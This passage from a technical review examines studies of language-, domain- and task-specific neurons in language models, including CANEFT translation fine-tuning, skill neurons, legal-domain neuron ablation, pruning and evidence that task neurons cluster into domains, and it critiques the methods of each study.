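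They also use the training data to explain why removing the Chinese neurons lowered the Llama model's GSM8K score by 10 points, Qwen's by only 1.3 and Mistral's not at all. They think the effect grows with the amount of Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw during training. But Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba and probably saw the most, so the results are in nearly the opposite order from what the explanation predicts. With only 150 problems, though, the differences may be partly chance.

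The main limitation is that nobody varied the training data, since the three models already existed. Languages, unlike academic subjects, also differ from one another in grammar as well as in tokens. A controlled experiment could train a small model on English text after replacing every token in half of the documents with a duplicate that has a new ID. The two halves would then have the same grammar and similar content but no tokens in common. If separate tokens are enough to produce domain-specific neurons, each half should acquire its own.

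### Adapting translation models

The distinction between general and domain-specific neurons is useful in machine translation. Training a translation model on medical documents can make it worse at translating software manuals, because both kinds of text depend on some of the same weights. Developers can try to limit this interference by training only selected neurons. In 2021, Xie and colleagues allocated neurons in multilingual translation models by importance. Related importance scores come from research on pruning, which removes the least important parts of a network.

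Jiang, Song and colleagues, in *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, build on that work. Their method, CANEFT, trains neurons that matter in several domains instead of those specific to one. It first scores each neuron in each domain by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the translation error. It then measures the mutual information between the importance score and the domain, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. For a single domain *d*, with the importance scores sorted into bins *i*, this is:

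$$\mathrm{MI}_d = p(d)\sum_i p(i\mid d)\,\ln\frac{p(i\mid d)}{p(i)}$$

CANEFT selects the 1% of neurons for which this value is high in every domain and freezes the rest of the model. Jiang and colleagues call these neurons "consensus-aligned" and say they carry translation knowledge that domains share. However, if a neuron is equally important in every domain, p(*i* | *d*) equals p(*i*), the logarithm is zero, and CANEFT doesn't select it. This suggests that the selected neurons matter for translation but vary in importance with the domain, so they aren't general neurons in the usual sense.

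The method still works well. Jiang and colleagues trained three models on IT, law, medicine and subtitles, and tested them on these domains and on translations of the Koran, which weren't in the training data. The table gives the average German-to-English BLEU score over all five domains.

| Neurons or weights trained | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.8 | 39.3 | 42.1 |
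| all weights | 38.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| domain neurons chosen by LAPE | 30.9 | 38.7 | 41.3 |
| random neurons | 28.9 | 38.6 | 40.8 |
| CANEFT neurons | 40.5 | 45.0 | 45.5 |

Training the neurons that LAPE selected for their domain-specific activity gave worse results than not training the model at all. In the two newer models, the results were barely better than those from training random neurons.

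CANEFT's advantage on domains absent from training varied by domain. In Llama 3.1-8B, it scored 20.9 on the Koran, compared with 20.6 for training random neurons and 19.3 without training. On Chinese microblogs, it scored 22.1, compared with 15.0 for random neurons and 17.1 without training.

Both selection steps seem necessary. On the four German domains used in training, the complete method averaged 51.1 in Llama 3.1-8B. Choosing neurons by mutual information alone gave 45.0, and choosing them by importance alone gave 43.4, about the same as the 43.2 for random neurons.

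## Task-specific neurons

Task-specific neurons are harder to identify than language neurons. Two tasks can use the same text and differ only in the instruction and the answer, but the benchmarks researchers compare usually differ in their text as well. A sentiment benchmark might consist of film reviews, each preceded by "Classify this review" and followed by "positive" or "negative". A summarisation benchmark might use news articles, a different instruction and answers a paragraph long. A neuron that is active mainly on the sentiment benchmark could be responding to any of these differences.

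| Confound | What the neuron might respond to | A suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| prompt template | the wording of the instruction | select neurons with some wordings and test them with others |
| answer format | having to reply with one word or letter | ask for the same judgement as a letter, a word and a sentence |
| label words | being about to write "positive" | use other words as labels |
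| topic | films | give the model several tasks on the same texts |

Some recent studies of other parts of a model include such controls. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. It uses eight templates for each of 12 tasks, and no two tasks share a template, because shared wording can make different tasks look alike inside the model. But each template contains wording specific to its task, such as "antonym" or "opposite", so a neuron that only detects those words could be mistaken for a neuron for the task.

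Models seem to represent tasks partly in words. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes attention heads whose outputs decode to words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. The paper also reports that accuracy on a task varies widely with the wording of the prompt, so neurons found with one wording may matter less with another.

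*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) separates a fact from the way a model has to express it by keeping a question about countries and continents fixed and changing only the answer format. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the subject matter of reasoning problems affected gemma-4-12b even more than it affected people, although it had no bearing on the correct answers.

Minimal pairs are another way to control for the template. Many of the 46 tasks in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* have their own template, but if both prompts in a pair use it, comparing them excludes neurons that respond only to the template. Most studies that look for task-specific neurons compare whole benchmarks instead.

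### Skill neurons

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons whose activation predicts the correct label. They studied RoBERTa-base, a 110-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, and adapted it to each task by *prompt tuning*. This method puts trainable vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the text and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

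For a task with two labels, 0 and 1, the researchers first calculate a neuron's average activation at one soft prompt over the training examples. They then treat the neuron as a crude classifier that predicts label 1 whenever its activation is above that average:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \text{share of examples on which } \mathbf{1}[a(x) > \bar{a}] = y, \qquad \mathrm{Pred} = \max(\mathrm{Acc},\, 1-\mathrm{Acc})$$

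Here *a*(*x*) is the activation on example *x*, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation, and *y* is the correct label. A neuron that predicts the correct label on 10% of examples has a predictivity of 0.9, because reversing its predictions would make them correct on 90%. A neuron's final score is its best predictivity across 127 soft prompts, averaged over five rounds of prompt tuning. The neurons with the highest scores are called *skill neurons*.

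The table compares the best neurons with the whole prompt-tuned model. MNLI has three labels, so its result combines two neurons. The last two columns show the results of the same search with a handwritten prompt and in a model with random weights.

| Task | Whole model | Best neuron | Best neuron, handwritten prompt | Best neuron, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 91.8% | 91.6% | 83.3% | 52.8% |
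| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 85.7% | 86.0% | 65.2% | 54.3% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| AG News (business or sport) | 98.8% | 98.9% | 95.9% | 62.7% |

Luck is not the main explanation. Searching tens of thousands of neurons at 127 positions will always turn up a few that look predictive by chance, but the best neuron in the random model reached only 52.8% on SST-2.

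Wang and colleagues conclude that the model acquires these neurons in its original training and that prompt tuning only makes them easier to find. This fits the results for sentiment and news topics, where a single neuron is highly predictive without any tuning, but it fits MNLI less well. With a handwritten prompt, the MNLI neurons reach 40.5% accuracy, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing, so much of their accuracy with trained soft prompts probably comes from the prompts.

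The researchers also tested whether the model needs these neurons by adding random noise to their activations. This reduced accuracy on the task much more than adding noise to randomly chosen neurons did. On a tweet sentiment task, disturbing the neurons found for film reviews hurt performance more than disturbing those found for other types of task, so these sentiment neurons aren't tied to films.

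Label words don't explain the result either. When the researchers replaced words such as "positive" with random words from the vocabulary and repeated the search, the neuron rankings had an average correlation of 0.87.

A skill neuron distinguishes between the answers *within* a task but need not be more active during that task than during any other, so it is not quite task-specific in the sense used so far. A neuron that was strongly active throughout sentiment classification, whatever the sentiment, would have low predictivity. In AG News, the labels are topics, so a neuron that separates business from sport may simply be domain-specific.

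In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let only the top 2% of neurons in the upper nine layers vary and fixed the rest at their average activations. After prompt tuning, accuracy was 89.3% on SST-2 and 70.0% on MNLI. Few neurons have to vary for one task, although the soft prompts could adapt to the smaller model.

*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (Ackermann and Ohmer, 2023) replicated the finding in RoBERTa and extended it to T5. On adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a model, T5's skill neurons were still among the most predictive, but RoBERTa's were not. The tuned RoBERTa prompts also did worse than chance on these examples. Some of RoBERTa's skill neurons may therefore track clues that usually go with the right answer rather than the property the task is meant to test.

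### Gradients at the markers in a prompt

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) studied a chat model, Llama-2-7b-chat, rather than small classifiers. They used eight tasks, including question answering, sentiment analysis and judging whether two medical questions match. Each prompt contained an instruction and five worked examples, with special tokens marking the beginning and end of each part.

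The researchers added noise to one token at a time in each layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct label. Disturbing the special tokens had the largest effect, so they built their score on those tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t \in S} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \delta = \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{gate}}}$$

*S* is the set of positions with special tokens, *L* is the model's error in predicting them, and $W_{\text{gate}}$ holds the gate weights. The 17,613 neurons (5%) with the largest gradients count as task-specific.

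Song and colleagues inhibited each neuron by multiplying its activation by 0 or 0.05, choosing the better value for each task. The table gives average accuracy on the task used to select the neurons and on the other seven.

| Neurons inhibited | Accuracy on the target task | Accuracy on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| random | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| chosen by LAPE | 42.3% | 35.3% |
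| chosen by gradients at all tokens | 36.1% | 39.8% |
| chosen by gradients at special tokens | 13.8% | 26.8% |

The special-token method has the largest effect on the target task, but the other tasks also lose more than half of their accuracy. With LAPE, the other tasks lose more accuracy than the target task does.

The results for individual tasks are less consistent than the averages suggest. Inhibiting the neurons chosen for a task left 21% of the original accuracy for classifying legal sentences and 12% for classifying emotions in tweets. For three of the eight sets of neurons, another task lost a larger share of its accuracy than the target task did.

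Much of the damage seems to come from the model no longer answering in the expected form. Sentiment accuracy fell from 68.8% to 3.3%, whereas guessing between two labels would give about 50% if they were equally common. In the published examples, the inhibited model drifts into unrelated text, for instance about pop stars, rather than choosing the wrong label. It still writes fluently, and perplexity on ordinary instructions rose from 3.48 to at most 3.68.

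The scoring rule accepts only exact matches, so the format of an answer matters even more. In one example, the expected answer is "seven" and the untouched model answers "7". After amplification it writes "seven", which counts as an improvement. On the task of matching medical questions, the untouched model scores 47.7%, while guessing between the two possible labels would score about 50%, so it had little measurable ability to lose.

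One would expect this pattern because the score is higher for neurons that help the model predict the markers around an answer. Such neurons could help the model detect that a short answer is due. They may also carry information about sentiment or emotion, but the experiment can't distinguish between these two roles.

Amplification, which multiplied activations by 1.5 or 2, gives even weaker evidence. Accuracy on judging cause and effect rose from 54.4% to 59.5%, but accuracy on the legal task fell from 76.0% to 69.0%. The eight target scores average 55.9%, slightly below the original 56.8%, although the paper's table gives the average as 54.0%.

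### Overlap between tasks and generalisation

In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, presented at COLING in January 2025, Leng and Xiong (2024) asked whether task-specific neurons can explain why training on one task sometimes improves another. For each of 12 benchmarks (six classification and six generation), they selected the 10% of feed-forward neurons with the highest absolute value of activation times gradient.

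The researchers trained Llama-2-7b on the tasks and then set the selected neurons to zero. Average classification accuracy fell from 87.7% to 76.0%, compared with 84.8% when they zeroed random neurons. The results for Bloom-7b1 were similar. These drops are smaller than those in the chat model but easier to interpret, because the trained model had presumably learned the answer format well and its accuracy stayed above chance. The experiment shows that the neurons matter, but not that they are specific to one task, because the researchers didn't test whether removing one task's neurons spared the other tasks.

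In a second experiment, training only the selected neurons raised average classification accuracy from 53.3% to 83.2%, while training the same number of random neurons raised it only to 54.8%. The small gain from random neurons is surprising, because 10% of the model's neurons hold well over 100 million weights. Training random neurons also worked badly for translation in CANEFT, so the choice of neurons probably matters, but the training settings may account for part of the gap.

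To study generalisation, Leng and Xiong trained the model on three tasks at once, changed the proportion of task-specific neurons they trained, and tested it on other tasks. Training more neurons on classification tasks steadily improved other classification tasks. The Jaccard overlap between the neurons for the training tasks and those for the test tasks rose too:

| Top share of neurons selected per task | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
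|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with other classification | 20.8% | 53.9% | 84.5% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Classification with generation | 12.9% | 41.6% | 71.5% | 83.5% | 100% |

Leng and Xiong suggest that overlap between the neurons selected for different tasks helps training on one task improve performance on others. But overlap has to reach 100% when every neuron is selected, so overlap and transfer between tasks would both rise with the number of trained neurons even if neither affected the other.

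Comparing task types at the same percentage of selected neurons is more informative. Each side of the comparison combines the sets for three tasks, so with 10% selected per task, the overlap expected by chance is between 5% and 16%, depending on how much the three sets coincide. The overlap among classification tasks is above this range, while the overlap between classification and generation tasks is within it.

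Overlap isn't enough for generalisation, since training on classification did not improve generation even when the overlap was complete. The researchers acknowledge that other factors matter, and suggest that writing a whole text may be harder than choosing a label.

They also compared the weights of the neurons for different tasks. The more similar the weights for two tasks were, the better a model trained on one task did on the other, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.97. Each correlation is based on only six models, three trained on classification and three on generation. A difference between those two groups could produce most of the correlation by itself.

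Training only task-specific neurons can reduce *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model gets worse at an old task when trained on a new one. Leng and Xiong trained Llama-2-7b on one task after another, changing only the current task's neurons each time. After four tasks, average accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 47.1% when they trained all the weights and 77.2% for a separate model per task. After eight tasks, the figures were 70.0%, 34.6% and 84.5%. Weighting each task's neurons by its similarity to the current task added about two points.

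Assigning a different random set of neurons to each task would also keep the tasks partly separate. Without a comparison to random sets, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right neurons.

### Legal reasoning and six other benchmarks

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, published by Onami, Ma and colleagues in June 2026, reports a broader test on seven open models and seven benchmarks. Three benchmarks are about law: LexEval (Chinese), LexGLUE (American) and LEXam (Swiss). The others are GSM8K (mathematics), MedQA (medicine), PIQA (physical common sense) and WMT19 (translation).

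The researchers score each neuron by its activation times the gradient of the correct answer's probability, averaged over training examples. They set the top-scoring 0.5% to zero and measure accuracy on separate test questions. They also count units in the attention layers as neurons, and these make up many of the neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Accuracy on the target benchmark fell to 5% or less in 45 of the 49 model-benchmark combinations. The exceptions were LexGLUE in Gemma-3-12B and three benchmarks in GPT-OSS-20B. Onami and colleagues tested the other six benchmarks each time to see whether the damage was specific to the target. They also counted the *shared neurons*, those in the top 0.5% for all seven benchmarks.

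| Model | Neurons selected per task | Shared by all seven tasks | Where the damage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | mostly the target |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | mostly the target |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | mostly the target |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | nearly all tasks, except with the GSM8K and LexGLUE sets |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | nearly all tasks, except with the GSM8K set |
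| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | nearly all tasks |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | nearly all tasks |

When the researchers left the shared neurons out of each set, the damage mainly affected the target task in all seven models. They conclude that some models have neurons with a general role, and that "genuinely task-specific neurons" emerge once these are excluded.

Neurons shared by every task's set may not play a general role in every model. In Gemma-3-12B, neurons with high scores on every task are not necessary for every task. All seven sets contain the same 1,310 neurons, so removing any one set removes all of them, yet performance on the other six tasks stays largely the same. But in Qwen3-8B, leaving 316 shared neurons out of the removed set stopped the damage from spreading to other tasks. A few of these may resemble the critical neurons discussed earlier, whose loss disrupts every task.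 Suppressing only the shared neurons would test this directly.

The results also depend on the 0.5% cut-off. With the top 1%, performance on nearly all tasks fell to near zero. With the top 0.3%, only some sets looked task-specific, such as the PIQA neurons in the two Qwen3 models. The researchers chose 0.5% because task-specific neurons showed up most clearly there, so the results are better evidence of what a well-chosen cut-off can reveal than of how many such neurons a model has.

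### Answer format in the legal study

Near-zero accuracy on multiple-choice questions is suspicious because it is far below the level of guessing, which is 50% on PIQA's two-option questions. The untouched models and the random controls also behave oddly:

| Model and benchmark | Untouched | Selected neurons suppressed | Random neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PIQA | 78.8% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
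| Qwen3-8B, LEXam | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, LEXam | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, PIQA | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIQA | 11.2% | 23.1% | 38.9% |

Suppressing random neurons can't add knowledge of Swiss law to Qwen3-8B. Its score probably rose because the unmodified model often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't parse, and the suppression happened to make them parseable. The same explanation applies to Gemma-4-E4B, whose score of 0.8% surely understates its knowledge of everyday physics.

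Suppressing random neurons changed the score by more than 10 points in 20 of the 49 combinations, raising it in 13 and lowering it in seven, although Onami and colleagues write that it left performance almost unchanged. Scores are still usually far lower when the selected neurons are suppressed than when random ones are, so the selected neurons do have a strong effect, but it is less clear what they affect.

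The overlaps between tasks also suggest that format matters. In four models, the neurons for the legal benchmarks overlap substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA. The paper interprets this as a sign of neurons important for reasoning in general, but all five benchmarks are multiple-choice, while GSM8K and WMT19 are not. Excluding only the neurons shared by all seven tasks would not filter out neurons that help only with multiple-choice questions.

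The score makes this more likely because, unlike the score in the work on good and bad neurons, it can be high for a neuron that promotes all the option letters equally.

Removing the MedQA neurons from Gemma-3-12B ruined its performance on MedQA but not on PIQA, so a general failure to answer multiple-choice questions can't fully explain the results. The neurons could still be tied to one benchmark's prompt template or to the kind of text it contains. Comparing the probabilities of the listed options would avoid unreadable answers, and rewording the prompts after selecting the neurons would show whether the neurons depend on the template.

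Question format may also be relevant to the study's claim about the three legal benchmarks. The neurons identified for these benchmarks overlap relatively strongly, and in three models suppressing one set tends weakly to harm performance on the other two benchmarks. This could reflect legal reasoning that spans jurisdictions, or the multiple-choice format that the benchmarks share. Testing legal questions with written answers would help separate the two explanations.

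The researchers suggest that influential neurons lie outside the middle feed-forward layers when inputs are long and complex, but their own results fit this poorly. In the Gemma models, the influential neurons tended to be in those layers for all seven tasks, while in Llama-3.1-8B they were concentrated in attention, even though the models answered questions from the same benchmarks. The location of influential neurons therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the input.

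### Pruning models trained for one task

Another way to look for task-specific neurons is to delete everything else. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, using versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics and for programming, each with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The researchers recorded each neuron's average absolute activation over each prompt, using 800 prompts from the target task and 800 from each of two "distractor" sets, one of questions about short passages and one of everyday conversations. They scored each neuron by subtracting its mean on distractor prompts from its mean on target prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over all prompts, a measure close to Cohen's *d*. They then physically removed the lowest-scoring neurons in each layer, which also made the models smaller and faster. The table gives accuracy on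 GSM8K for the mathematics models and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the code models.

| Neurons removed | 7B mathematics | 1.5B mathematics | 7B code | 1.5B code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| lowest 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| lowest 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| lowest 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
| lowest 35%, then retraining | 73.8% | 51.3% | 68.3% | 31.1% |

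Random pruning, repeated with two different selections of neurons, did more damage to the target task at every pruning level. Removing the *highest*-scoring neurons did far more damage. The models were close to failure after losing 5% of their neurons this way and failed completely at about 10%.

The distractor tasks provide the best evidence of specificity. Removing the 10% of neurons with the highest scores reduced target accuracy to nearly zero but left the models' answers to the distractor prompts relatively similar to the originals. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons did the opposite, changing the answers to the distractor prompts the most. General damage to the models would not produce both results.

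But the neurons could be specific to a domain instead of a task. Mathematics problems contain numbers and quantities, Python requests contain programming terms, and the distractors are mostly ordinary prose. Siam and colleagues also recorded activations only while the model read the prompt, not while it worked out the answer. A neuron that responds to digits would therefore score highly whether or not it does arithmetic. A closer comparison would ask the model to either solve or summarise the same word problems.

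They chose not to compare mathematics with code because they thought the two share underlying structure. This avoids penalising neurons that help with both, but it doesn't show whether either ability has neurons of its own. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiment, code neurons damaged performance in mathematics, which suggests that many neurons would be common to both.

Accuracy also doesn't measure all of the damage. After the 7B mathematics model lost 30% of its neurons, it got stuck repeating itself in 99.7% of its replies, but it still scored 68.7% because it often reached the right answer before the repetition began. In worse cases, models started producing nonsense early in the reply and never reached an answer.

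Retraining with small added weight matrices recovered much of the lost accuracy and reduced the repetition. With 35% of its neurons removed, the 1.5B code model repeated itself in 92% of its replies before retraining and 1.5% afterwards. Retraining the models that had lost their highest-scoring neurons the same way would be more informative. If a little training restored the ability, those neurons would be important for using it but probably not the only place the model stores it.

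## Whether task neurons group into domains

The three categories suggest a hierarchy. Neurons for one task, such as adding two numbers, would belong to a larger group for formal reasoning, and general neurons would serve every group. If models are organised this way, tasks in the same domain should share more neurons than tasks in different domains, and removing one task's neurons should mostly damage related tasks.

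Some neurons fall between general and language-specific. In Llama 3.1-8B, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* assigns 57.6% of the neurons for Chinese to a group shared with Japanese. No other language in the study has most of its neurons in a single shared group.

Overlap between pairs of tasks can't establish a nested order by itself. Suppose tasks A, B and C have 1,000 neurons each, and each pair of tasks shares 100. The shared neurons could be the same 100 for every pair, forming a common core, or a different 100 for each pair, with no neuron serving all three tasks.

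### Early evidence of grouping

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested 576 narrow functions in two models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Most involved distinguishing two senses of a word, 39 involved telling true facts from false ones, and eight were classification tasks such as judging sentiment. For each function, they selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose activations best separated positive examples from negative ones. Functions of the same kind shared more neurons than functions of different kinds.

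They then checked whether these neurons were concentrated in particular experts. Switch Transformer has built-in experts. For T5, they used MoEfication, which sorts a layer's neurons into groups that tend to be active together, without changing the model. The table gives the share of groups that contained significantly more of the selected neurons than expected by chance.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
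|---|---|---|---|
| T5, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5 with untrained weights, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch Transformer, built-in experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |

Random groups of neurons often appear specialised for word senses, because the same neurons are good at many of these functions and any group containing a few of them looks specialised. The fairest comparison is therefore between real and random groups in the same trained model. The difference between them is largest for tasks.

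The T5 result is partly a product of the method, because MoEfication groups neurons that are active together, and such neurons will tend to be good at the same functions whether or not training has produced anything like a module. Applying MoEfication to an untrained T5 would show how much of the result comes from the method, but Zhang and colleagues grouped their untrained model's neurons only at random. Switch Transformer's experts avoid this problem, although its router may make the neurons in an expert more alike by sending them similar tokens.

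Adding noise to about 3% of T5's experts reduced average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Disturbing whole experts did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons once the noise affected more than 6% of the last four layers. The researchers conclude that neurons in an expert cooperate, but redundancy could also explain this result, because neurons that are active together probably include some that can replace one another.

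In *Configurable Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for broader groups of neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, comparing seven abilities: coding, mathematics, linguistic analysis, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. Setting the top 5% of neurons for one ability to zero generally raised perplexity most on prompts that needed that ability. But removing the knowledge neurons from Llama or the translation neurons from Mistral damaged all seven abilities. The researchers suspect that these two sets included neurons that are active on most inputs.

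Their score is also poorly suited to finding neurons that serve a whole domain. It measures how well a neuron's activity distinguishes one ability's prompts from the rest. With seven equally large groups of prompts, a neuron active only on coding scores 1, and one equally active on all seven scores about 0.14. A neuron active on both coding and mathematics scores about 0.5 for each, so it ranks below neurons active on just one ability, even though it is the kind of neuron a "formal reasoning" group would contain.

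### Related texts and untrained models

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, studied Mistral 7B and an image classifier. They scored each neuron by dividing its average magnitude on one kind of text or image by its average magnitude on a broad reference set. The published formula shows the inverse ratio, presumably by mistake. In Mistral, they removed the highest-scoring neurons for each kind of text until next-token accuracy on that text fell by about 20%, then tested the model on other texts and on MMLU.

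Removing a domain's neurons sometimes hurt related subjects more than unrelated ones. Without the neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles, the model kept only 65% of its original score in professional medicine and 70% in college biology, but 100% in high-school European history. But removing the neurons for a collection of philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of its original level, while removing the proceedings' own neurons reduced it only to 78%. The proceedings are in many languages, so the neurons removed for philosophy may have included some for non-English text.

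Related texts, such as PubMed abstracts and full PubMed articles, also shared selected neurons in an untrained Mistral model with random weights. Pochinkov and colleagues interpret this as structure present before training, which training then refines. A simpler explanation is that related texts contain similar tokens, which produce similar activations even in a random network. Overlap between related tasks is therefore weak evidence of learned groups unless it exceeds the overlap in an untrained copy of the model.

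The researchers also applied MoEfication to both trained and untrained models, a comparison missing from the T5 study. The selected neurons were more concentrated in particular groups in the trained models. In Mistral, this was clearest in the early and late layers. Training seems to add some grouping, though part of the original effect probably came from the method.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

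*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Pengrui Han and colleagues at MIT, tests most directly whether task neurons group into domains. The researchers divided 46 tasks into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Neuroscientists haven't tested many of these tasks on people, so some of the domain assignments are educated guesses.

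Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different correct answers. One arithmetic pair is "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", and a social pair asks how Ali feels after winning a competition and after losing it. Han and colleagues scored neurons using attribution patching at the last token before the answer. For each task, they summed each neuron's scores over all pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using only tasks on which a model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of pairs.

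The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of 2,000 neurons, that means about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains, compared with about two for random sets.

The 120 shared neurons aren't necessarily a general core, because different pairs of tasks may share different neurons. Attribution patching also misses general neurons that are equally active on both prompts. The study therefore provides much better evidence about domains than about general neurons.

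The researchers also used a clustering algorithm to form four groups from the overlaps. The groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers set the number of groups, so this doesn't show that the overlaps naturally form four. Domains may also contain smaller groups, since arithmetic tasks share neurons whether the problems use digits or words.

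For the ablation test, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task and, while the model did another task, replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't. The table breaks down both results by domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Lost by other domains when this domain's neurons are changed | Lost by this domain when other domains' neurons are changed |
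|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two-thirds of the within-domain comparisons. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average to 19.1 points, still far above the damage to other domains.

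The evidence for a social domain is the weakest. Social tasks share significantly more neurons with one another than with other tasks, but the difference in ablation damage isn't statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). Changing the neurons of other domains lowers accuracy on social tasks nearly half as much as changing the neurons of other social tasks does. The social tasks range from recognising sadness to working out who is whose boss, so they may not depend on a single shared ability.

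### Larger sets and other replacement values

The grouping is much clearer among the highest-scoring neurons. The next table gives the overlap averaged over all six models, and the ablation results for Qwen2.5-32B alone.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
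| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Han and colleagues point out that overlap rises automatically as the sets get larger, but this explains very little of the fall in the first ratio. At 5%, chance overlap is 2.6%, and subtracting it from both figures only raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the fall occurs because lower-ranked neurons are less specific to a domain. The result suggests that the model has a small group of fairly specialised neurons and many that serve several domains, rather than four separate parts.

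The replacement value also affects how large the damage looks. A value from the other prompt in the pair pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas zero or an average mainly removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the three methods gave these losses within each domain, in percentage points:

| Domain | Value from the other prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
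| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Setting one domain's neurons to averages or zeros lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, so the damage remained specific, but it was also much smaller. The neurons can strongly influence which of two answers the model gives, but the model usually still answers correctly without them. The headline loss of 25.9 points is therefore better evidence of their influence than of how much the model needs them.

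The researchers also tested the effect on written answers by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band's behaviour would change if it were left in a hot car. Setting the top 5% of language neurons to zero produced errors in grammar and word forms but left the physics correct. Setting the physical-reasoning neurons to zero produced grammatical sentences with incorrect physics. One would expect this pattern if the domains were separate, but it comes from a single question.

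### Could similar prompts explain the grouping?

Tasks in a domain often have similar wording, which could make them share neurons even if they required different reasoning. Han and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that does well on the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 2.7, and fell to 1.6 when they excluded the language tasks. They conclude that the grouping depends on the model being able to do the tasks.

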